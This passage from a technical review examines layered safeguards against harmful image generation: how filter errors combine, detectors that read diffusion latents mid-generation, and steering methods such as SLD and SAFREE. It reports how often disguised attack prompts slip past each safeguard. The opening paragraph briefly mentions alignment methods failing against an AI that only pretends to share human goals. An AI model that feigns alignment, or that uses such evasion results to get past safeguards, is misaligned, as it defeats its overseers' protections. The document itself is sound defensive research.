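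*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) raises the same concern about AI safety methods. Ten methods that each fail 10% of the time would all fail once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if their failures were perfectly correlated. The paper compares seven methods against seven conditions that might defeat them. Training on human feedback, training on AI feedback and using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one share almost all of their weaknesses. Representation engineering, which reads and edits a model's internal activations, has a different pattern of weaknesses. That is mildly encouraging for in-process safeguards, but the comparison is based on reasoning rather than measurement, and it concerns dangers such as a model that only pretends to share human goals.

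### Measuring diversity

A classifier ensemble is a group of classifiers that decide together, and researchers have tried to measure with a single number how differently its members err. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, compared ten such measures and came to doubt that they help much in building real ensembles.

One of their examples shows why. Three classifiers decide by majority vote. Two are always right and the third is always wrong, so the vote is always right. A measure based on how evenly the classifiers split gives this group the highest possible diversity score. If a copy of the bad classifier replaces one of the good ones, the vote is always wrong, but the diversity score doesn't change.

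Shipp and Kuncheva tested ten measures against ten ways of combining classifiers. Only two measures tracked combined accuracy reasonably well, and only for two of the combination methods. One of them, double fault, is the share of cases that both classifiers get wrong. For harmful requests, this is the share that both layers miss, which is the left-hand side of the two-layer formula. An operator who can run both layers on the same requests should therefore count joint misses directly and use the correlation mainly to understand them.

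### Harmless requests

A harmful request gets through only if every layer misses it, but any single layer can refuse a harmless one. If three layers each wrongly refuse 5% of harmless requests and their errors are independent, together they let through $0.95^3$, or about 86%, and refuse about 14%. The total refused would be 5% if the layers all refused the same harmless requests, and 15% if their errors never overlapped.

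When layers overlap, they therefore refuse fewer harmless requests in total, but also fewer harmful ones. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that a layer that differs from the others has a larger downside, because it refuses harmless requests that the others would have allowed.

Adding a second layer can block many harmless requests, because most requests are harmless. Suppose 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful. Adding the detector from the opening example to the prompt filter stops 18 more of them if the two layers' misses are independent, or 12 more if the correlation between misses is 0.5. If each layer refuses 5% of harmless requests, independently of the other, adding the detector also blocks about 4,700 more harmless requests. If the rate were 0.05%, the share of real traffic that Anthropic's text system flagged, it would block fewer than 50 more.

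### Where the formula stops applying

The formula applies to a fixed set of requests, but an attacker can change that set. In the example with two detectors, an attacker who notices that disguises work will stop sending plain requests. The share that passes the filter and detector A then rises from 6.5% to 32%, although neither layer has changed. Against detector B, the attacker does best with plain requests, and only 0.6% of those pass. The miss rate on the worst type of request is therefore more informative than the average. Even that rate is no guarantee, because an attacker can tune the wording to both layers at once and find requests unlike any in the test set.

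Alotaibi and Ahmed explain that attacking each layer separately shows which harmful goals an attacker can achieve past each one, but not whether a single prompt would pass them all. A prompt tuned to be fluent enough to pass one filter may be easy for another to detect. They conclude that only attacks on the assembled system can measure its protection.

A layer can also change the input to later layers. Steering, for example, changes the image that the output filter checks. If steering removed only the most obvious harmful details, the filter might pass an image it would have blocked without steering.

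Alotaibi and Ahmed measured an effect of this kind on harmless requests. They put seven layers around Vicuna-7B, which by itself refused 8% of 100 harmless prompts. When they tested the layers one at a time, 60% of the prompts were refused by at least one layer. If the layers' errors had been independent, that figure would have been 81%. The full system refused 83%, including 23 prompts that no layer had refused alone. Two of the layers change how the model generates its reply. One adds an instruction that encourages refusal, and the other runs several altered copies of the prompt and takes a vote. Together they seem to have caused refusals that neither caused separately.

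### Veto, weighted score and cascade

The calculations so far assume a veto: the system refuses a request if any layer flags it. Littlewood and Strigini discuss this rule for intrusion detectors. Adding a detector can only increase the share of attacks caught, but it also adds false alarms and running costs. An operator who wants three independent layers together to refuse no more than 5% of harmless requests has to limit each to about 1.7%, and the stricter limit makes each layer miss more harmful requests.

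A weighted score combines the layers' scores and compares the result with one threshold. Suppose the prompt scores 0.6 and the half-finished image scores 0.7. A veto that blocks when either score reaches 0.8 would let the request pass. With equal weights, the combined score is 0.65, so a threshold of 0.6 would block it. Averaging can also dilute a strong signal. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 average 0.5, so the request passes, although the veto would have blocked it.

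With a suitable threshold, a weighted score can reduce both misses and false refusals, because it uses how strongly each layer signals harm. But the operator needs labelled examples scored by every layer to choose good weights. If two layers read nearly the same evidence, weights chosen separately will count it twice. The system also has to wait for every layer's score, so if one layer scores the finished output, the weighted score can't stop generation early.

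A cascade first runs a detector that needs little compute, then passes the requests it flags to a detector that needs more. It refuses a request only if both detectors flag it. Its effect on errors is nearly the opposite of a veto's. The table again uses miss rates of 20% and 10%, and assumes each layer wrongly flags 5% of harmless requests.

| Rule | Harmful requests missed, independent errors | Harmful requests missed, correlation 0.5 | Harmless requests refused, independent errors | Harmless requests refused, correlation 0.5 |
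|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | 2% | 8% | 9.8% | 7.4% |
| Cascade | 28% | 22% | 0.25% | 2.6% |

A cascade misses a harmful request if either stage misses it, so it now helps if both stages miss the same requests. In practice, operators would set the first detector, which takes less computation, to flag far more. Suppose it misses only 2% of harmful requests and flags 10% of harmless ones, while the second detector still misses 10% and wrongly flags 5%. If their errors are independent, the cascade misses 11.8% of harmful requests and refuses 0.5% of harmless ones. Running the second detector on every request would miss 10% and refuse 5%. The cascade avoids about nine-tenths of that computation, but the 0.5% figure is probably too low because the two detectors will often flag the same harmless requests.

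If the more compute-intensive detector works the same way in a cascade as it does alone, the cascade can't catch anything that this detector would miss when run on every request. An activation probe that serves only as the first stage therefore saves computation without directly adding protection. However, the savings can let the operator use a stronger second stage than would be practical to run on every request, which is part of the appeal of the cascade in Anthropic's text safeguards.

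## Tests of detectors that read an image while it forms

A detector inside an image generator adds protection only if it catches harmful requests that get past the prompt and output filters. Researchers have mostly tested such detectors without those filters, so the results are better evidence of how accurate the detectors are than of how much protection they would add.

### Three designs

The simplest of these detectors is In-Generation Detection (IGD), by Yang, Shi and colleagues. Stable Diffusion 1.5 runs as usual for the first five of its 50 denoising steps. IGD then copies the latest noise prediction and flattens it into a list of 16,384 numbers, which a five-layer neural network uses to classify the request as harmful or harmless. If the request is classified as harmful, generation stops. Otherwise, the remaining 45 steps run unchanged.

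Liu, Zhang and Long (2025), in *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems*, reuse more of the generator. Ordinary cross-attention matches each position in the latent to the words of the prompt. Their detector, Wukong, matches the positions to seven fixed words for kinds of harm, such as "violence" and "sexual":

1. The generator runs to step 10 and pauses just before its last cross-attention layer.
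2. The generator's own text encoder turns the seven words into vectors, and its existing cross-attention weights score how well each word matches each position in the half-formed image.
3. For each word, Wukong averages the features of all positions, giving more weight to those that match.
4. A small trained network turns each average into a probability. If the highest exceeds 0.5, generation stops.

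Steps 2 and 3 amount to one formula:

$$F = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

$Q$ holds the vectors for the seven words, $K$ and $V$ hold two versions of the latent features, and $d$ is the length of each vector. The weights that produce $Q$ and $K$ come from the generator, so only the weights that produce $V$ and those in the small final network are new.

IGD and Wukong both depend on the internal format of a particular generator. A company that runs several generators would need a detector for each. Yang, Pan and colleagues designed FlowGuard to avoid this by turning every latent into an ordinary small picture, which a single shared classifier can then score. The conversion is linear:

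$$\hat{x}_t = W z_t + b$$

Each colour value in the 128 by 128 pixel sketch is a weighted sum of numbers from the latent $z_t$, plus a constant. Each generator needs its own weights $W$ and constants $b$, but the smallest converter has only 12 parameters. Fitting it to 100 pairs of latents and decoded images was enough to produce recognisable sketches. FlowGuard blurs the sketch to suppress noise, then classifies it. Its training starts with nearly finished images and moves in stages to noisier ones, ending with steps 20 to 30.

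### IGD compared with prompt filters

Yang, Shi and colleagues trained IGD on 1,400 harmful prompts from I2P, a public collection covering seven kinds of harm, and 1,400 harmless captions from the COCO photograph collection. They tested it on 647 other I2P prompts and 647 captions. For a second test, they disguised 200 sexual prompts with five automated attacks. IGD's training included no disguised prompts.

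| Detector | Accuracy, plain / disguised | AUROC, plain / disguised | False positives at 95% detection, plain / disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGD | 91.0% / 93.9% | 0.955 / 0.981 | 26.1% / 7.4% |
| OpenAI moderation tool | 57.5% / 66.1% | 0.889 / 0.932 | 44.5% / 34.7% |
| GuardT2I | 51.7% / 65.2% | 0.872 / 0.969 | 56.9% / 15.1% |
| Latent Guard | 57.3% / 61.3% | 0.669 / 0.705 | 85.6% / 79.2% |
| NSFW-text-classifier | 58.8% / 71.1% | 0.587 / 0.628 | 90.7% / 90.5% |
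| Detoxify | 50.5% / 56.4% | 0.566 / 0.716 | 98.3% / 90.4% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 57.0% / 72.8% | 0.534 / 0.745 | 99.5% / 97.6% |
| Aliyun Text Moderation | 52.8% / 56.9% | 0.528 / 0.569 | 100% / 100% |

IGD has by far the highest accuracy, but accuracy depends on where each tool's threshold is set. Half of the test prompts were harmless, so a tool that never flagged anything would be 50% accurate. OpenAI's tool would score 57.5% if it caught 15% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless captions. Its AUROC of 0.889 shows that its scores were informative but its threshold was much too high for this task. The tool was judging text, and a prompt can lead to a harmful picture without being offensive to read.

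If an operator lowered the threshold of OpenAI's tool enough to catch 95% of the plain harmful prompts, the tool would also flag 44.5% of the harmless captions, compared with 26.1% for IGD at the same catch rate. IGD is still better, but by much less than the accuracy figures suggest. On disguised prompts, GuardT2I ranked cases almost as well as IGD did, although its accuracy was only 65%.

The same problem affected IGD. A version with three layers instead of five was 50.2% accurate, no better than guessing. But its AUROC was 0.965 and its false-positive rate at 95% detection was 16.1%, both better than the five-layer version's. Yang, Shi and colleagues chose five layers, but they would probably have had a better detector with three layers and a different threshold.

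Two further tests suggest that IGD and prompt filters have different strengths, which is roughly what an operator would want from two layers. One test used 500 prompts from the web forum 4chan, selected for toxic language. Detoxify classified 99.7% of the cases correctly, OpenAI's tool 95.0% and IGD 89.7%. The other used 404 prompts from Lexica, a gallery of AI images and their prompts. IGD was 93.2% accurate on these, and no prompt filter exceeded 62.4%. However, Liu and colleagues note that the I2P prompts also came from Lexica users, so IGD had trained on similar material.

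### What IGD learned to recognise

IGD's harmful training prompts came from an AI art gallery and its harmless ones from photo captions, so a classifier could do well partly by telling art prompts from captions. The 4chan result suggests that IGD doesn't rely only on this difference, because the 4chan prompts were chosen for having sentence structures similar to COCO captions.

A harder test uses harmless prompts that come close to a harmful subject. Li and colleagues ran 1,600 of them through several detectors, after adapting the trainable ones with 200 similar prompts. IGD wrongly flagged 15.8% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 16.2% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The corresponding rates were 20.4% and 18.2% for Wukong, 32.5% and 26.1% for GuardT2I, and 5.3% and 8.3% for Li and colleagues' own detector. Even the lowest of these rates would be a problem for a service whose users often ask for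 medical illustrations or classical nudes.

IGD's labels are also based on the prompt rather than the resulting picture. Liu and colleagues generated images from I2P prompts, and GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, labeled only 32% of them unsafe. If the share is similar for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a detector that predicted harmful pictures perfectly would flag about 32% of the I2P prompts and none of the captions, for a score of about 66% on IGD's test. IGD scored 91%, so it flags many prompts that would have produced a harmless picture. Some operators may want to block those too, but the figure doesn't measure how well IGD predicts what the picture will show.

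IGD did better on the disguised prompts than on the plain ones in the main test because the prompts were different, not because they were disguised. Yang, Shi and colleagues also tested the 200 sexual prompts before disguising them, and IGD's false-positive rate at 95% detection was 6%, about the same as after disguise. In the main test, the rate was 26% for a different 100 sexual prompts from the same collection. They state that the 200 prompts were not in the main test, but not whether any were in the training set. Such an overlap could explain the lower rate.

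The more reliable finding is that disguising a prompt barely affected IGD. This supports the idea that a generator represents harmful content similarly however the user words the request. But the attacks were designed to get past other safeguards. Neither Yang, Shi and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tried an adaptive attack, in which prompts are optimised against the detector being tested.

Yang, Shi and colleagues compared IGD's attack success rate with those of methods that suppress unwanted concepts, including Safe Latent Diffusion. IGD averaged 10% on plain prompts, against 81% to 92% for the others, but this comparison is best ignored because the rates measure different things. The rate for the other methods is the share of images in which a classifier found nudity, while IGD's is the share of harmful prompts it failed to flag, whatever the images showed. The nudity figures are also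 hard to believe. According to them, a model retrained to remove nudity produced it for every hate prompt but for only 76% of the sexual ones.

### Tests that label the finished image

Liu and colleagues built a dataset that avoids the labelling problem. They used Stable Diffusion XL, a larger model from 2023, to generate ten images for each of 7,640 prompts, and GPT-4o-mini to label every image. The same prompt often produced both safe and unsafe images. A prompt filter gives one answer per prompt, so it must misclassify some of the images from such a prompt.

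Wukong's AUROC was 0.955 on this dataset, 0.877 on I2P and 0.936 on CoPro, a public set of prompts written by a language model. The best prompt filter, OpenAI's tool, reached 0.783, 0.818 and 0.838 on the same sets. On three sets of disguised prompts, Wukong's AUROC fell to between 0.834 and 0.918, while no prompt filter exceeded 0.651. Wukong did worse on I2P than IGD had, as would be expected if predicting the picture is harder than recognising the kind of prompt. However, the generators and test sets differed, and Liu and colleagues also used COCO captions as harmless examples.

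The evidence comparing these detectors with output filters is weaker. Liu and colleagues claim accuracy comparable to that of image checkers, but they explain in an appendix that they didn't compare the two directly. Their labels came from a model that looked at the finished images. If they had tested that model as an output filter, it would have scored almost perfectly because it would have been graded against its own labels.

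*InGuard* made a fairer comparison by training the same type of neural network once on finished images and once on estimates of the image made about halfway through generation. On all five generators, the halfway detector had the lower F1 score, a measure that combines the share of harmful images caught with the share of flags that are correct. The difference was small, between 0.3 and 1.7 percentage points.

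### Transfer to other generators

Yang, Pan and colleagues trained FlowGuard's classifier on images from five generators and tested it on images from those five generators and four others. People labelled the test images, and FlowGuard classified each one at step 20 of 50.

| Generator | Used in training | Accuracy | Harmful images caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt | Yes | 87.2% | 93.5% |
| FLUX.1 | Yes | 90.7% | 91.7% |
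| FLUX.2 | Yes | 86.8% | 89.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Yes | 86.1% | 89.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Yes | 90.2% | 88.4% |
| Qwen-Image | No | 82.9% | 87.1% |
| Z-Image | No | 89.1% | 84.8% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | No | 74.5% | 66.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | No | 80.5% | 65.0% |

FlowGuard transferred well to two of the unseen generators but missed about a third of harmful images on the other two, so an operator couldn't know in advance which result to expect from a new generator. It also often flagged harmless images. The published figures imply a false-alarm rate of roughly 8% to 28%, depending on the generator, with the highest rate on Qwen-Image.

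Yang, Pan and colleagues report that FlowGuard improves F1 score by over 30% compared with existing image checkers. But they ran those checkers on the noisy sketches from step 20, which the checkers weren't designed to judge, and one checker flagged every sketch. An operator would run the checkers on finished images. The paper doesn't compare FlowGuard with IGD or Wukong.

Liu and colleagues also tested Wukong on two older Stable Diffusion models, and its AUROC was within 0.01 of its score on Stable Diffusion XL. All three models have the same basic architecture, and Wukong reuses weights from whichever one it protects, so these results are weak evidence of how it would perform on other generators.

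Li and colleagues tested IGD and Wukong more broadly. They set every detector to flag 5% of harmless prompts, then measured the share of harmful prompts each one caught, averaged over eight sets of sexual and violent prompts, many of them disguised.

| Detector | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion XL | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Z-Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' detector | 94.9% | 94.8% | 94.8% | 92.4% | 95.8% |
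| IGD | 90.8% | 87.1% | 83.8% | 75.9% | 79.8% |
| Wukong | 84.2% | 86.9% | 80.0% | 77.6% | 76.2% |
| Latent Guard | 40.3% | 40.3% | 42.0% | 42.8% | 41.2% |
| GuardT2I | 40.0% | 39.9% | 40.7% | 41.8% | 40.3% |

This test is the best evidence so far that detectors inside the generator can beat prompt filters, because every tool had the same false-positive rate. However, Li and colleagues designed the winning detector and adapted the others to the newer generators themselves, so the test is not neutral. GuardT2I's average is also low partly because it caught at most about a quarter of the violent prompts, although it caught about 84% of one set of sexual prompts.

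IGD and Wukong both got worse on newer generators, though the labels may exaggerate the decline. Li and colleagues count a disguised prompt as harmful whether or not it produces a harmful image. On Z-Image, IGD caught only 37% of one set of attack prompts. *InGuard* reports that only 11% of prompts from the same collection produced a sexual image on Z-Image-Turbo, a faster version. Attackers had tuned the prompts to older models, so some of IGD's apparent misses may have been prompts that would not have produced a harmful image.

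### Which denoising step to read

Checking later gives a detector a clearer image but saves less computation. Most of the results show this trade-off. FlowGuard's average F1 score rose from 0.75 at the earliest steps tested to 0.95 near the end. Wukong's AUROC was already above 0.7 after one step and peaked within the first ten. Liu and colleagues give an example of how much the first step determines. They started an image with a prompt about a girl covered in blood and switched to a prompt about a dog on grass from the second step onwards, but the finished image still contained blood.

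Reading several steps also helps. With the false-positive rate fixed at 5%, Li and colleagues' detector caught 92.2% of harmful prompts when it read only step 15 and 94.5% when it combined steps 5, 10 and 15. When they instead set the threshold using a separate group of harmless prompts, as an operator would have to, the version that read only step 15 flagged 10.4% of new harmless prompts, and the combined version flagged 4.2%.

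IGD departs from the usual pattern. Its accuracy on plain prompts was 91.0% at step 5, fell to 80.8% at step 15 and recovered to 90.3% at step 50. Yang, Shi and colleagues don't explain the dip. They also report each step's accuracy on the same prompts as the headline result, so the choice of step 5 may make IGD look slightly better than it is. A version that read ten steps spread across the run was 97.0% accurate, but it couldn't stop generation early.

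One possible explanation is that IGD relies on different signals at different steps. At step 5 the latent is still mostly noise, so the differences between requests may come mainly from the prompt. By step 50 they may come mainly from the picture, and at step 15 perhaps neither signal is especially clear. Tests for *SafeRedir* (2026) fit this explanation. Detectors that read only the latent could tell harmful from harmless only in later steps. One that read only the text flagged 93.5% of a set of disguised prompts in at least one step, but its overall success rate was 51.7%. *SafeRedir* therefore combines the prompt, the latent and the step number.

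If this explanation is right, the step at which a detector reads the image affects what it adds to the other layers. An early detector would work much like a prompt filter that uses the generator's interpretation of the request, and it might miss the same prompts as the system's prompt filter. A late detector's misses would overlap more with the output filter's. None of these papers measures either overlap.

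### Computation saved by stopping early

A blocked request takes much less time if generation stops early. Li and colleagues found that stopping after step 15 saved 61% to 72% of the time. On Stable Diffusion XL, the time fell from 6.6 to 1.9 seconds. The detector in *InGuard* skips 50% to 56% of the denoising steps for the requests it blocks. Liu and colleagues report that Wukong takes 1.9 seconds to reach a decision, while generating the whole image and then checking it takes more than 10. Their timings for each component imply that 50 steps and decoding take about 7.9 seconds, not counting the image checker.

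These savings apply only to blocked requests, but an operator has to run the detector on every request. Wukong's classifier takes 0.12 seconds, and stopping at step 10 saves about 6 seconds. Leaving aside the computation used by any output filter, Wukong would reduce total computation only if it blocked more than about 2% of requests. If one request in a thousand were harmful and there were no false alarms, it would use about 20 times as much computation as it saved. The classifier's running time is still under 2% of generation time, so an operator should judge such a detector mainly by what it catches.

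FlowGuard probably saves much less time per image on many systems than its paper reports. Yang, Pan and colleagues found that linear conversion took 0.2 seconds, compared with 8.1 seconds for the standard decoder, but Liu and colleagues timed the standard decoder at 0.46 seconds on Stable Diffusion XL. Linear conversion also needs far less memory, under 500 megabytes compared with about 3,100 for one image, which matters more to an operator who wants to check several steps of every run.

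### No test alongside the other filters

None of the papers on IGD, Wukong and FlowGuard reports testing its detector together with both a prompt filter and an output filter. Yang, Shi and colleagues tested seven prompt filters, each on its own. Liu and colleagues tested a different seven, also each on its own, and didn't test image checkers. Yang, Pan and colleagues tested image checkers only on unfinished images and didn't test prompt filters.

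The published totals don't show how many harmful prompts IGD and OpenAI's tool would miss together. In its main test, IGD missed 72 of the 647 harmful prompts, or about 11%. OpenAI's tool caught roughly 97 of the 647 at its standard threshold, assuming that it flagged no captions. Those 97 could include all 72 of IGD's misses or none of them, so the pair could have missed anything from 0% to 11%. Yang, Shi and colleagues could find the figure for their own test by comparing the two tools' answers prompt by prompt.

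Testing these detectors together with a good output filter matters more. The comparison in *InGuard* suggests that a detector run halfway through generation does slightly worse than the same kind of detector run on the finished image. Unless the two make different mistakes, the earlier one would mostly stop images that the output filter would block anyway.

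## Tests of methods that steer an image away from harmful content

A steering method is designed to make a run end in a harmless picture, whereas a detector stops the run. Several steering methods greatly reduce the number of harmful images, but the estimated reduction varies widely between papers, and researchers have hardly tested steering together with ordinary filters.

### Safe Latent Diffusion

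Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, introduced the method that most later work either extends or competes with. To the two runs of the denoiser that classifier-free guidance needs at each step, Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) adds a third, with a text $S$ that lists 20 kinds of unwanted content, such as violence, nudity and theft. It then subtracts a safety term $\gamma_t$ from the push towards the prompt:

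$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing) + s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing) - \gamma_t\big], \qquad \gamma_t = \mu_t\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, S) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing)\big]$$

SLD chooses the strength $\mu_t$ separately for each number in the latent. It depends on the difference $d = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, S)$ at that number:

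$$\mu_t = \begin{cases} \min(1,\; s_S\,|d|) & \text{if } d < \lambda \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The formula in the original paper has a maximum instead of a minimum, but the paper's text describes a cap, and *SP-Guard* (Yu and Moon, 2025) gives the formula with the minimum.

Suppose that for one number the denoiser predicts 0.10 with the empty prompt, 0.30 with the user's prompt and 0.31 with the unsafe text. SLD's medium setting uses $\lambda = 0.01$ and $s_S = 1{,}000$. The difference $d$ is 0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01, which is below $\lambda$, so the safety term switches on. The cap limits its strength to 1. With the usual guidance scale of 7.5, the combined prediction falls from 1.6 to about 0.03, and the prompt loses almost all influence over that number. If the prediction with the unsafe text were 0.25 instead, $d$ would be 0.05, and SLD would not change the combined prediction.

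The term also takes effect only after a warm-up period, so that the picture's composition can form first. The warm-up lasts 15 steps in the weak setting, 10 in the medium setting and 7 in the strong setting. The maximum setting has no warm-up, and its $\lambda$ of 1 switches the term on almost everywhere. All settings except the weak one add momentum, which strengthens corrections that keep pointing the same way.

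Schramowski and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the 4,703 prompts of I2P, which they created, and made ten images per prompt. Automatic classifiers judged 39% of the images inappropriate without SLD, 19% with its medium setting and 9% with its maximum setting. The classifiers' false-positive rate was roughly 9%, so few of the images flagged at the maximum setting may have been harmful. With negative prompting, a simpler technique that replaces the empty prompt with the unsafe text, 18% of the images were judged inappropriate, about the same as with SLD's medium setting.

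SLD also helps users who never asked for anything harmful. When the prompt was a nationality followed by "body", such as "Japanese body", over 75% of the images for Japan showed nudity, compared with an average of 35% across 50 countries. SLD's strong setting reduced this to about 12% for Japan and 9% on average. Without SLD, a checker that blocked nudity would have blocked most of the images for Japan.

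### Why SLD fails on some prompts

Later tests found SLD much weaker against prompts that attackers had optimised, and Yu and Moon trace this to the formula. The cap of 1 limits the correction however harmful the prompt is. Below the cap, the strength grows with the gap between the predictions for the prompt and the unsafe text, so it is zero where they match exactly, which is where a correction is most needed. At the maximum setting, the correction spreads over the whole picture, changes harmless areas and can produce a different picture that is just as harmful.

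Their own method, SP-Guard, uses the first ten steps to measure how closely the prompt's direction matches the directions of unsafe concepts. It then sets the steering strength for that prompt and corrects only the areas that the unsafe concepts affect most. On average, four image classifiers flagged 25.2% of I2P images without steering, 10.0% with SLD's maximum setting and 11.2% with SP-Guard. SP-Guard was slightly less effective than SLD on these prompts, but it kept the images much closer to what the generator would have produced without steering.

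### SAFREE: changing the prompt's embeddings

Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFREE*, steer mainly by changing what the denoiser receives from the text encoder:

1. The operator lists unwanted phrases. Their embeddings define a subspace, which contains every direction that combinations of the phrases can produce.
2. SAFREE leaves out each token of the prompt in turn and measures how far the average of the others lies from the subspace. If leaving out a token puts the prompt unusually far away, that token was probably supplying the unwanted meaning.
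3. It removes the unwanted directions from each such token's embedding, then projects the result back onto directions found in the original prompt, so that the denoiser receives something close to normal input.
4. The more this changes the prompt, the more denoising steps use the altered version.
5. During those steps, SAFREE also weakens some of the features that carry the picture's broad structure and colour.

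Yoon and colleagues compared SAFREE with SLD on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The percentages for the five prompt sets below are attack success rates for nudity. The prompts in every set except I2P come from automated attacks. The last row gives scores on TIFA, a test made up of questions about pictures generated from harmless prompts, such as whether they show the right number of objects.

| Test | No steering | SLD, medium | SLD, maximum | SAFREE |
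|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 17.8% | 14.2% | 11.5% | 3.4% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 83.1% | 64.6% | 57.0% | 11.4% |
| UnlearnDiff | 69.7% | 64.8% | 47.9% | 28.2% |
| P4D | 98.7% | 93.4% | 74.2% | 38.4% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 95.7% | 94.2% | 83.7% | 58.5% |
| TIFA, harmless prompts (higher is better) | 80.3% | 78.2% | 72.0% | 79.0% |

SAFREE gave better protection than SLD on every set and did less damage to harmless requests than even SLD's medium setting, but more than half of the MMA-Diffusion prompts still succeeded. Results were mixed on two newer generators, Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Diffusion 3. SAFREE reduced the success rate on MMA-Diffusion from just over 50% to about 17% on both, but Stable Diffusion 3 still produced nudity for 43% of the Ring-A-Bell prompts, down from 65%.

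Most of the benefit comes from changing the embeddings. Adding the adjustment in step 5 lowered the success rate from 46.1% to 38.4% on P4D, but only from 59.8% to 58.5% on MMA-Diffusion. Steering also slows generation. SAFREE and SLD both took about 9.8 seconds per image, compared with 6.8 seconds for most of the retrained or edited models in the same test.

### One denoising step in Detect-and-Guide

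*Detect-and-Guide* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) first locates the harmful part of the picture and then steers only that part. The researchers tested the method only on nudity. It uses cross-attention to find where the half-formed picture matches the words "nude person". With the ordinary embeddings for those words, the matched area spread into the background and onto a cat. The researchers therefore adjusted the embeddings using eight generated images, five with the nude areas marked and three with no nudity.

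After five warm-up steps, each denoising step goes as follows:

1. The denoiser processes the latent with the user's prompt, and Detect-and-Guide stores the features that enter its cross-attention layers.
2. It matches these features with the adjusted embeddings. This gives a map of the picture with a value between 0 and 1 at each position.
3. It measures the area where the map reaches at least 0.5. If there is no such area, the correction has zero strength and the step continues as usual.
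4. Otherwise, it selects every position with a value of at least 0.01. The strength of the correction there depends on the size of the area found in step 3 and on the map's value at that position. If the area covers a tenth of the map, strengths range from 0.5 to 2.5.
5. The denoiser also makes a prediction for a text describing the unwanted content. Detect-and-Guide subtracts its push with the same formula as SLD, but with the new strengths in place of $\mu_t$. It does this only at the selected positions, and only for the numbers that the unwanted text affects most.
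6. The program removes the corrected noise prediction from the latent and starts the next step.

Unlike SLD, this method can exceed a strength of 1 where it finds a large nude area, and it does nothing where it finds none.

Li, Zhang and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate four images for each of 931 sexual I2P prompts, then counted exposed body parts with an automatic detector. The steering method they tested reduced the count from 1,070 to 86, while SLD's strong setting reduced it to 207. The same method reduced the count from 3,279 to 389 on Ring-A-Bell prompts and from 2,732 to 612 on MMA-Diffusion prompts. SLD's weak and medium settings slightly increased the count on Ring-A-Bell prompts.

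These numbers aren't attack success rates, because one image can contain several exposed body parts. They also include bare male chests, which many operators would allow. Those made up 166 of the 389 detections that remained on Ring-A-Bell. On harmless prompts, the model-based score for how well images match their prompts was 0.72 with the method and 0.70 without it, so this measure showed no damage.

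The method fails when a prompt triggers a harmful image that the generator has memorised from its training data. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that such an image settles within the first few generation steps, often fewer than five. Steering begins after that, when little of the image can still be changed.

### DTVI: two stages of steering

Tan, Wang and Wang (2026) argue in *DTVI* that editing a few suspicious tokens isn't enough, because a text encoder spreads the meaning of a harmful request across the whole prompt. Their method, DTVI, has two stages. The first uses harmful and harmless example prompts to learn a direction for each of seven kinds of harm, then moves every token's embedding away from those directions. It limits the total change to 10% of the embedding's size.

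The second stage works inside the denoiser. At each step and in each cross-attention layer, DTVI measures how far the features $h$ point in a harmful direction $v$ and subtracts a multiple of that component:

$$\tilde h = h - \max\big(0,\; \beta\,\langle h, v\rangle\big)\,v$$

Tan and colleagues set $\beta$ to 2, which reverses the harmful component instead of removing it. For example, a component of 3 becomes −3. A component that already points away from the harm does not change.

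DTVI was tested on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with a vision-language model judging the images. Compared with the same generator without steering, DTVI reduced the number of harmful images by an average of 89% across the seven I2P categories, while SLD's maximum setting reduced it by 76%. On violent Ring-A-Bell prompts, DTVI's reduction was only 62%.

Tan and colleagues also ran each stage alone, which gives a rough idea of whether the two stages fail on the same requests. The table shows the number of harmful images that remained as a share of the original number. The last column is the product of the first two, which is the share expected if the stages failed independently.

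| Prompts | First stage alone | Second stage alone | Both stages | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P, sexual | 20.0% | 26.0% | 5.3% | 5.2% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 44.4% | 10.0% | 2.5% | 4.4% |
| P4D | 73.0% | 31.3% | 13.3% | 22.8% |

On one set, the combination worked as well as it would if the two stages failed independently, and on the other two it did better. This is encouraging for layered protection, but both stages are parts of one steering method. The first also changes the second's input, so it may weaken a harmful request enough for the second to prevent a harmful image, which a filter that passes a prompt unchanged can't do.

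DTVI steers every request, including harmless ones, while *SafeRedir* changes only the prompts it classifies as harmful. For harmless prompts, DTVI's images differed from the originals by 0.43 on LPIPS, a measure of visible difference where 0 means identical, and *SafeRedir*'s differed by 0.10. Averaged over four sets of sexual prompts, DTVI reduced harmful images by 94% and *SafeRedir* by 89%. Tan and colleagues defend steering every request because a selective method gives no protection when its classifier misses a harmful one. That would be a good reason to accept some damage to harmless images if attackers could easily fool the classifier, but DTVI's extra protection on these prompts was small.

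### How comparable the results are

*Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) reports the most recent retest of SLD and SAFREE and describes an addition to both. SLD uses one description of unwanted content to decide what to look for, what to subtract and when to stop. The addition makes these decisions separately at each step. It can suppress the unwanted content strongly, make a milder correction that protects the rest of the picture, or add nothing.

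Five papers tested SLD and a newer method on MMA-Diffusion prompts. The papers counted different things, so the table shows the percentage reduction from each paper's result without steering.

| Newer method | What the researchers counted | Reduction with SLD | Reduction with the newer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFREE | Successful attacks | 13% | 39% |
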